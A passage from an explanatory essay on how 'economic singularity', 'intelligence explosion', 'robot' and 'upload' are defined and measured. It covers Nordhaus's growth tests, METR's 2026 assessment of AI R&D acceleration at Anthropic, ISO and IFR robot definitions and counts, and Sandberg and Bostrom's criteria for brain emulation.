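Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets the threshold at 20 percent a year. The invented economy of the previous section, which doubled every three years, grew by about 26 percent a year. That is fast enough for Nordhaus's singularity but not for Davidson's explosive growth.

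Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, models an economy with two inputs, labor and "information capital" such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with the other when relative prices change. If it is below 1, cheaper computing eventually stops raising growth, because labor and other scarce inputs limit production. If it is above 1, producers shift steadily toward the input that keeps improving, until information capital makes nearly everything, including more information capital. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed amount of labor, and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though capital receives almost all the income.

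In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the rate of innovation stays constant in this simulation. Growth accelerates because information capital takes over production, and no machine has to design a smarter one. An economic singularity of Nordhaus's type could therefore occur without Good's intelligence explosion.

Growth could also speed up if consumers spent a rising share of their money on the goods whose production improves fastest. In American data, Nordhaus finds a slight tendency the other way, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He also shows that this mechanism could never produce unbounded growth, so his six tests for a singularity concern production.

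| What the theory predicts | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
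| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The overall ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though not for computers in the latest period | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad gains through 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. He extends the two positive trends in a straight line, which puts it about a century away or more. The productivity result is strong evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2014. His dates deserve less trust, and he himself calls such projections "primitive". A straight line is a poor way to date an event that consists of acceleration, and the φ = 1.5 economy in the worked example would also have looked ordinary for decades. His data end before the first large language models, so his tests are more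 useful today than his results.

### How quickly the loop closes

Economic acceleration and the intelligence explosion are separate claims. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with Hanson's model of an economy staffed by emulated human brains. In that model, output doubles within months because owners can copy workers as fast as they can buy computers, but no worker is smarter than a human. He argues that an intelligence explosion depends on the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

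He describes three outcomes. If returns shrink fast enough, the result is a "fizzle", in which millions of machines as able as John von Neumann accomplish little more than one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. If each round of improvement is roughly enough to produce the next, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. If returns are well above that level and arrive quickly, a single system might pull far ahead of everyone else.

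The speed of growth depends on delays as well as returns. In the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control, because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. Yudkowsky writes that with the same multiplication but no late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

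*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, applies both ideas to AI. It distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip design and the building of chip factories. Forethought expects AI to automate these in that order, and each later type of explosion includes the earlier loops. The last column of the table gives the possible growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

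| Form | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research, including algorithms and data | Months, to train a model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Also research on chips | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Also all labor in making chips | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³ times, using energy captured on Earth |

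Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The odds apply after full automation and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Forethought's threshold for acceleration is equivalent to φ = 1. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, each doubling of output comes sooner than the last. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort (range 0.4 to 3.6). If research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software, then at 1.2 each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. At 0.4 each takes nearly three times as long as the one before, so progress slows. The available evidence is therefore consistent with both acceleration and slowdown.

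The three forms would look different to outsiders. A software explosion could be sudden and local, since a company that already owned enough chips could run the whole loop itself. A full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and robots in many places, and it would show up in economic statistics much longer before its peak than a software explosion would. Forethought considers it plausible that a software explosion will begin, stop after improving effective compute about a thousandfold, and be followed by slower growth through chips and factories.

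### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The newest evidence concerns the software loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, showed acceleration. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate, the same difficulty as in the worked example.

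Epoch AI could show that progress had sped up, but not how much of the change came from AI doing AI research. To examine this question, staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

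The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

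METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Two details weaken the estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

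Readers cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other AI developers move faster. The public version therefore offers one published index and the judgment of an evaluator who saw more. METR's willingness to criticize the redactions counts in its favor, but outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted evidence supports 80 percent or a much lower share.

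Of the nine meanings in Sandberg's list, the assessment is most relevant to self-improving technology, since AI appears to be speeding up the development of better AI. It is also evidence of accelerating change, though in a single field. It is only partial evidence for an intelligence explosion, because people still direct that development. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". The assessment does not address whether anyone has built a superhuman mind, whether the future has become unpredictable or whether a new form of society is emerging. METR also did not measure chip factories or the world economy, so its figures provide little evidence about a full-stack explosion or 30 percent growth.

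### Does the acceleration compound?

A single doubling of the pace could be a shift to a faster exponential or the early part of a curve that goes to infinity in finite time, depending on whether the pace keeps rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

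Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If compute did not speed up, methods must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

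Other estimates are lower, but they measure different things. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was of similar quality. METR published his note, but some of his colleagues disagree with it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. People often misjudge such effects, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the answers.

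Cotra warns that if better models speed up researchers who then build still better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also includes the main reason for doubt, which is that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

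Later measurements could help settle the matter. Growth with a constant doubling time, however short, is exponential, while compounding acceleration would keep shortening the doubling time. The difference may be hard to detect, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

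Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. It could therefore meet the threshold before its progress had doubled. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra judged from METR's findings that the company already had.

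## What counts as a robot

"Robot" is the only one of the four words that names things people can already buy. An international standard defines the term for engineers, and an industry body counts robots every year. The word also has an older meaning, an artificial person, and many forecasts use it in that sense.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", the name of a company. His brother Josef had suggested the word, from *robota*, Czech for the forced labor that serfs owed their lords. Čapek's robots are living workers made in a factory. A scientist named Rossum discovered a substance that behaves like living tissue, and a younger Rossum, an engineer, used it to build a simplified human with only what a worker needs. The factory mixes organs in vats and spins nerves like thread. The robots look like people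 and are sold as cheap labor, until they revolt and kill every human but one.

Audiences soon pictured robots as metal machines, and Čapek complained in a 1935 newspaper column that he had never meant anything made of sheet metal and cogwheels. Engineers later used the word for programmable arms that look nothing like people. Čapek's robots would probably not meet the current engineering definition, which requires a mechanism.

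### The ISO definition, clause by clause

That definition comes from ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), also known as ISO 8373:2021. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" whose purpose is locomotion, manipulation or positioning. Each part excludes something:

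- *Programmed*: the machine follows instructions in its control system, which ISO treats as part of the robot. An ordinary hand drill has none.
- *Actuated mechanism*: it has moving parts and a source of power that drives them. An unpowered exoskeleton, a frame that supports a worker's body, fails this condition.
- *A degree of autonomy*: it can do its task on the basis of its current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in.
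- *Locomotion, manipulation or positioning*: it travels, handles things or puts them in place. A heating system that switches itself on does none of these.

The autonomy clause is the vaguest, because ISO sets no minimum. A note to the standard suggests judging autonomy by the quality of a machine's decisions and its independence from people, and cites metrics for medical equipment. Engineers can therefore compare how autonomous two machines are.

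ISO has a separate and mostly narrower definition of an industrial robot. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, goes through its conditions for the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the robot industry and publishes the standard statistics:

- *Automatically controlled*: the machine runs a task program, and nobody steers it with a joystick.
- *Reprogrammable*: a user can change its motions without altering the hardware.
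- *Multipurpose*: a user can adapt it to a different application by altering the hardware.
- *Manipulator*: it consists of segments that pivot or slide against one another, like an arm.
- *Three or more axes*: a user can program its motion in at least three directions, straight or rotary.
- *Place and use*: it stands in a fixed place or on a mobile platform, and automates work in an industrial environment.

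The 2021 standard no longer explains "reprogrammable" or "multipurpose", so Müller takes their explanations from the 2012 edition. It also leaves "industrial environment" undefined, and Müller points out that a workshop or a laboratory might or might not be one. IFR avoids the problem by using mechanical structure instead, so its industrial statistics include every robot with a typical industrial build, wherever the buyer uses it. An industrial arm that mixes drinks in a bar therefore appears in both the industrial and the service figures.

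ISO defines service robots and medical robots as kinds of "robot", but it defines an industrial robot as a kind of "manipulator" and does not mention autonomy. An arm that repeats the same weld all day, whether or not a car door is in front of it, is clearly an industrial robot, but it is a borderline case of a robot in general because it senses little beyond the position of its own joints.

### Five hard cases

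A technician may use a remote-controlled arm to handle radioactive material from behind a window. ISO lists this kind of machine, the teleoperated manipulator, as an example of a "robotic device", which uses robot technology but does not meet the whole definition of a robot. Müller leaves such arms out of the industrial statistics. IFR's *Definition Service Robots 2026* counts some remotely operated machines in the service and medical figures, such as those for search and rescue, security, care at home, diagnostics, surgery and rehabilitation. This is partly because the law may forbid autonomy in such work. An arm that a surgeon steers can therefore count as a medical robot. Remote-controlled machines that inspect pipes count only if they have some basic autonomous function, such as navigation.

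A washing machine has a program and a motor, and many models weigh the load and adjust the water automatically. It doesn't travel, so whether it counts as a robot under ISO's general definition depends on whether tumbling clothes is "manipulation", which the definition leaves unclear. A description on IFR's website is stricter. It requires a service robot to be programmable in two or more axes, which excludes a machine whose drum turns about a single axis.

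A self-driving car meets the ISO definition of a robot, but IFR leaves self-driving passenger vehicles out of its statistics on the ground that they belong to the car industry, which it does not represent. It does count outdoor delivery robots, though it acknowledges that they face similar challenges in traffic. It also excludes military robots, because it promotes peaceful uses of robots. Neither exclusion depends on what the machine can do, but IFR does consider autonomy in other cases. It generally leaves out drones but may count a fully autonomous one, and it excludes automated guided vehicles, which follow markers or outside commands around a warehouse, because they cannot choose their own path.

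A software agent, such as a program that books travel or writes code, may be far more autonomous than a welding arm, but it has no mechanism, so it is not a robot in ISO's sense. ISO does class perception, reasoning and planning algorithms as robotic technology. A software agent would become part of a robot if an engineer connected it to an arm. Newspaper stories about "robots" taking office jobs are usually about software, which no robot count includes.

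A humanoid that a human operator steers part of the time is the hardest of the five to classify. ISO's definition requires only a degree of autonomy, and a machine that balances and walks by itself while a person guides its hands seems to have some. The checklist in IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a form for manufacturers, requires autonomous operation, with no teleoperation or remote control. It leaves unclear whether a machine that can work alone but usually has help qualifies. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of an IFR press release, most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often need a human operator. On a strict reading of its checklist, IFR may be counting machines that it should leave out.

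When a manufacturer mounts an arm on a wheeled platform that navigates on its own, IFR counts the platform as a service robot and the arm as an industrial robot. Anyone who adds the service and industrial totals together will count that machine twice. A humanoid on wheels looks much like the same machine with a second arm and a head, but it counts as one robot in the humanoid survey.

### How many robots Japan had

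In the early 1980s, American officials worried that Japan was pulling ahead in factory automation, and they could not agree on how many robots it had. *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported estimates from 3,000 to over 47,000, depending on the definition. It attributed part of this range to the difficulty of distinguishing simple robots from "hard automation", meaning machinery built for one specific set of tasks that often has to be torn down when the product changes.

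A background paper in OTA's report, by Paul Aron of the brokerage Daiwa Securities America, shows where the disagreement came from. The Japan Industrial Robot Association sorted robots into six classes. The American trade association, the Robot Institute of America, counted only reprogrammable machines with variable motions, which ruled out two of the six. The table gives Aron's estimates of how many machines were operating in Japan at the end of 1980, with two of the classes combined.

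| Japanese class | How it works | Number | Robot by the US definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual manipulator | A person operates it | 8,790 | No |
| Fixed-sequence robot | Repeats set steps that are hard to change | 56,460 | No |
| Variable-sequence robot | Repeats set steps that are easy to change | 6,100 | Yes |
| Playback and numerically controlled robots | Replay motions an operator has demonstrated, or follow numerical data | 3,460 | Yes |
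| Intelligent robot | Senses changes and decides how to proceed | 1,690 | Yes |
| Total | | 76,500 | 11,250 |

Under the American definition, Japan had 85 percent fewer robots. Aron also counted only "sophisticated" robots, which excluded variable-sequence machines as well, and found 5,150. His Japanese total is far above the 47,000 in the main text of the same report. OTA's low figure may come from the sophisticated category, since Aron counted 3,198 such robots at the end of 1979.

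The size of Japan's lead depended on the definition of a robot. Aron put the number of robots operating in the United States at 4,370. The Japanese total was more than 17 times as large, but about 2.6 times as large when the American definition was used for both countries. OTA warned that definitions could also affect spending, because the way a federal program defined robotics might determine which companies it helped.

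Even after choosing a definition, Aron had trouble applying it. The line between fixed-sequence and variable-sequence robots depends on whether a user can "easily" change the instructions. The Japanese association did not report the two classes separately until 1979, so Aron had to estimate how many variable-sequence robots were operating at the end of that year. He chose 4,300 rather than 10,250, which would have raised his US-definition total for 1980 from 11,250 to 17,200.

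The following year, Hogge and Cutchin (1983) made another count for the US International Trade Commission, *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*. They excluded manual manipulators and fixed-sequence machines and put the number of robots in Japan through 1982 at about 31,900. That was 64 percent of the total outside the Communist countries and more than four times the American number. Their figure for 1980 was 14,246, about 27 percent higher than Aron's under the same definition. It lies between the totals from Aron's lower and higher estimates, so the uncertain split between the two classes may explain the difference.

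By Aron's numbers, the American definition removed six out of seven of Japan's robots in 1980. Comparing 31,900 with OTA's 47,000 would suggest that it removed only about a third, but those figures come from different years, and the number of robots was growing quickly.

Customs officials had no settled definition either. Hogge and Cutchin reported that countries using the common customs nomenclature classified most imported robots by function, as spraying equipment, lifting machinery or welding apparatus.

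Japan's statistics later moved closer to those of other countries. Müller warns that the IFR's historical data have a break between 2000 and 2001, when statisticians harmonized definitions and coverage internationally. Calculations of growth in Japan's number of robots across those years will mix real change with reclassification.

Current totals also depend on assumptions. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release from September 2026, reports 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. For every country except Japan, IFR estimates the number by adding up the past 12 years of installations and assuming that each robot works for exactly 12 years. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 that suggested 15 years might be more accurate, and expects cheap modern robots to last less than five.

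How many robots the world bought in 2025 depends on what counts as a robot. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots. According to LiveNews.co.nz, suppliers also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, about 34.2 million consumer robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. The service-robot figures cover only the suppliers sampled by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which strongly discourages comparing them between editions of its report.

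### The arm, the full substitute and the artificial person

Economists who study how robots affect jobs usually mean industrial arms, because IFR's data cover them. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses these data to compare American local labor markets whose industries had adopted robots to different degrees, and finds that robots reduced employment and wages. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) estimates that employment falls by 1.6 percent for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

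In Japan, by contrast, Adachi and colleagues found that robots raised employment. Their data from the Japanese association cover 1978 to 2017 and include robot prices. The price of welding robots, which carmakers bought, fell sharply, while the price of assembly robots, which electronics companies used, fell less. By comparing industries, they estimated that a 1 percent fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent. In local labor markets, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2 percent. They also cite a German study in which robots reduced manufacturing jobs but increased service jobs.

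Other economists use "robot" for any capital that can replace a worker. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna distinguish "robot" capital from ordinary capital by how easily each substitutes for human labor. A robot in this sense can have any shape and any number of axes, and it can be software. The extreme case is a machine that does everything a worker can do, at lower cost. This case is also the relevant one for surveys about when machines could do every job.

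Adachi and colleagues' model helps to show how far that machine is from an industrial arm. They arrange the tasks in an industry along a line from 0 to 1, with those that suit robots best at the start. Robots can do every task up to a frontier, F, and none beyond it. Leaving out changes that affect the whole economy, the change in an industry's employment is approximately

change in employment = task shift + (σ − ε) × change in production cost

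The task shift is negative because robots take over work when F moves to the right. The second term can be positive. In it, σ measures how readily producers substitute one task for another, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If robots cut costs by 10 percent, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1.5, the second term is (0.5 − 1.5) × (−10 percent), or plus 10 percent. If the task shift is minus 4 percent, employment grows by about 6 percent, because the industry sells more and still needs people for the remaining tasks.

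A full substitute raises F to 1, leaving no tasks for people. As long as the machines are cheaper than workers, the industry then employs nobody, however much it sells. The Japanese result depends on F staying well below 1, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen when F reaches 1.

Futurists often use "robot" in a sense closer to Čapek's, for an artificial person with goals and general intelligence who could hold a job, run a company or rebel. Moravec's robots become people of this kind and eventually surpass their makers. Hanson's artificial workers are emulations of human brains, and many of these emulations would never need a body.

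An argument equivocates when it uses evidence about industrial arms to support a conclusion about artificial people. A typical example starts with research showing that robots reduce employment, adds that companies will soon sell robots that can do anything a person can, and concludes that the existing research shows how many jobs those robots will destroy. "Robot" means a programmable arm in the first step and an artificial worker in the second. Extending the estimates shows the problem. If each additional robot per 1,000 workers cut employment by 1.6 percent, about 63 would eliminate all employment in America, while the same number would more than double employment in Japan if each raised it by 2.2 percent. Neither study supports this extrapolation, because both measured the effects of a small number of arms that do a few tasks.

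Optimists make the same mistake when they argue that artificial workers will create jobs because factory robots did in Japan. New jobs appeared there partly because robot arms could not do the rest of the work. An artificial person could do that work too, including installing and repairing other robots. Research on industrial arms is still useful for forecasting the effects of more industrial arms, and IFR predicts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

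Robot counts can mislead in the same way. The number of industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years, but factories could double it again by buying more welding arms of the type they already own. Growth in the count therefore doesn't by itself show progress toward humanlike machines.

### Moravec's timetable

Moravec made unusually specific predictions about artificial people. In his book *Robot* and an article in *Scientific American*, both from 1999, he described four generations of "universal" robots and compared each to an animal. He based his predicted dates on the growth of computing power.

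| Expected by | Comparable to | What the robots would do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage | Separate machines do some of these chores, but few homes have a general-purpose robot |
| 2020 | Mouse | Adapt and learn from success and failure on the job | Partly true: engineers train robots with machine learning, mostly before the robots start work |
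| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a mental simulation of the world | Not yet due, though engineers already train robots in simulation |
| 2040 | Human | Reason abstractly and generalize | Not yet due |

Whether Moravec's prediction for 2010 came true depends on what counts as one of his robots. As a list of chores for robots, the prediction did fairly well. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale years before 2010, household machines make up most of the 34.2 million consumer robots that suppliers sold in 2025, and delivery robots exist. But Moravec was describing a person-sized mobile machine that could do all these jobs by running different programs, and that robot is at least sixteen years late. IFR's *Humanoid Robots*, a summary of a position paper, says that mass adoption of humanoids as universal household helpers may not happen in the near or medium term.

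Events have also come in a different order than Moravec expected. He thought robots would master simple physical chores first and abstract reasoning last, as animals did in evolution. But AI programs without bodies are already speeding up research at Anthropic, as METR found, while humanoids often need a human operator. Moravec himself noted in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He could still be right about 2040, but the robot's body may be harder to perfect than its reasoning.

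OTA reported in 1982 that some computer scientists were even more optimistic. They thought that, with enough research money, they could bring a flexible, intelligent robot to market within the decade. It would move freely through unstructured surroundings and do many kinds of work on command. OTA itself wrote that commercial robots with such abilities might be one or two decades away. Both estimates were too early, although factories kept buying industrial arms throughout the period. Whether a forecaster saw steady success or repeated failure would therefore have depended on whether they were counting arms or waiting for the flexible robot.

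### What a humanoid forecast counts

Reuters (2026), in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, reports IFR's first count of humanoids, about 7,000 sales in 2025. The article also cites a Bank of America Global Research estimate that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If the count and the estimate are both right, the market will grow almost thirteenfold from 2025 to 2026.

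Some of that growth may come from different definitions. IFR's checklist requires a humanlike torso, arms, legs or wheels, humanlike perception and autonomous operation. Its figure of 7,000 leaves out military and consumer humanoids and covers only machines taller than 140 centimeters. The Unitree G1, a popular Chinese model about 130 centimeters tall, is too short. Reuters does not give the bank's criteria. If the bank includes small or consumer models, its figure of 90,000 covers machines that IFR's leaves out.

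The phrase "1.2 million by 2030" is also ambiguous. If it means shipments in 2030 alone, the market would have to grow by about 91 percent a year from 2026, and manufacturers would ship more humanoids in 2030 than the 806,000 industrial robots that IFR expects factories to install in 2029. If it means total shipments from 2026 through 2030, growth of about 50 percent a year would be enough, and manufacturers would ship around 460,000 humanoids in 2030.

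A humanoid that has been shipped may also not be in productive use. IFR asks manufacturers to report installations, which it defines as the start of productive operation at the customer's site, but it accepts shipment figures from manufacturers that cannot report installations. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids from 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to generate data for AI models. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, were testing single- or double-digit numbers of them per plant.

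IFR's press release, by contrast, describes the 7,000 robots as intended for commercial and professional uses "beyond R&D and entertainment". Both statements can be true if the release refers to what manufacturers designed the robots for and Bieller to what buyers do with them. For a forecast about jobs, what buyers do matters more. The release also lists obstacles to wider use, including safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry.

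A forecaster could therefore predict shipments correctly but misjudge how much work robots will do. If companies bought 1.2 million humanoids and used most of them to collect training data, the shipment forecast would come true with little direct effect on employment. IFR's count, on the other hand, could miss robots that do work, because it excludes consumer models. If families bought humanoids to vacuum, dust and take out the garbage, Moravec's prediction for 2010 would finally come true, but IFR would not count those robots.

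## What counts as an upload

Nobody has uploaded a person, but in March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Neuroscientists agreed with the company about much of what it had built, but disputed that it counted as an upload.

People use the word for at least four things:

1. A simulation of brain activity, which produces outputs like a brain's by whatever means.
2. An emulation of a generic brain, which works the way brains of that species work.
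3. An emulation of one individual's brain, with that individual's memories and habits.
4. The survival of a person, who lives on in a computer.

A program can imitate a brain's outputs without working like a brain. An emulation of a generic human brain would work like a brain but would not have any actual person's memories. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation of a particular person's brain would be that person.

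### Simulation and emulation

In computing, an emulator is a program that reproduces how another machine works. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of a Commodore 64 emulator, which copies the old computer's instruction set and timing well enough to run its original software unchanged.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied this idea to brains. A simulation, in their terms, mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results. They give a strict version in a footnote. Suppose a system has a state x that changes at each step in response to an input I, and produces an output O:

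x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It also emulates the first if the states of the two systems can be matched one to one so that both follow the same rule, f, for changing state.

For example, one device might count button presses and light a lamp when the count is odd, while another has a switch that turns its lamp on or off at each press. The lamps always match, so the second device simulates the first. But it does not emulate it, because the counter enters a new state with every press, and so records the total, while the switch has only two states.

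No brain model could meet the strict definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two almost identical brains would soon behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then behave differently from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way.

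No one yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops affecting the larger behavior. If no such scale exists, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible. At a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, most participants thought an emulation would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps ion channels or the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought it might also need the states of individual protein complexes, at least at first.

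Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the same distinction. An emulation, they write, implements the original's causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Alone, this would let a modeler choose a very coarse level and call almost anything an emulation, so they also define a "minimal brain emulation", which must meet a standard for features such as wiring, cell types and the ability to learn. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum may still be inaccurate, since they measure faithfulness separately. The report does not address consciousness or the preservation of personality, so it does not define what would count as surviving an upload.

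Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, defines an emulation as an artificial system that reproduces all the relevant behaviors of another system by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. For a brain, the relevant behaviors are cognitive processes. In the group's account, whether a model is good enough depends on its purpose. The same model might be adequate for studying a disease but not for uploading, where success can depend on internal states that an observer could not fully infer from outward behavior.

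All three definitions exclude programs that only act like a brain, as well as some very large models. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on clusters of graphics chips, but with simplified biology. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole human brain to use in such a simulation. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of a whole brain. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

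### The 2008 success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out levels of success.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A map of one brain's components that combines the scan with the parts list |
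| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behavior and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a normally human job |
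| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

The first two levels describe data, not a working brain. Levels 3 to 5 are matters for neuroscience, and researchers can in principle test whether a model reaches them by comparing it with real brains. Level 6a depends partly on what employers and colleagues accept, while levels 6b and 6c depend on philosophy. Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine level 6 in detail. They call its achievements poorly understood and hard to define in measurable terms, and say it is not obvious how these achievements relate to one another or to levels 4 and 5.

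Even this careful document uses "person emulation" in two senses. The text defines it as an emulation that reproduces a particular mind, but the table of criteria uses it for level 6a, the ability to fill a social role. A forecaster who promised a "person emulation" by some date could therefore mean an emulation that can do an accountant's job well, or one that continues the mental life of a particular accountant.

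### A skilled worker or a surviving person

Hanson's forecasts about emulated workers require only that the emulations do their jobs well. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines companies scanning some highly productive people and running many copies of each. Because an owner can always make another copy, competition drives wages down toward the cost of the computers. If an emulated accountant costs $2 an hour to run and human accountants charge $40, owners who want more business will keep cutting their price until it is close to $2. This happens even if the emulation isn't conscious or isn't the same person as the accountant who was scanned, because clients are paying for the accounts.

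Such a worker could even be a species-generic emulation rather than an individual one. It could learn accountancy, and if it ran 100 times as fast as a human brain, twenty years of education and experience would take about ten weeks. Some of Hanson's other forecasts, such as those about the emulations' friendships and customs, require humanlike psychology, but none of them requires that anyone survive the scan.

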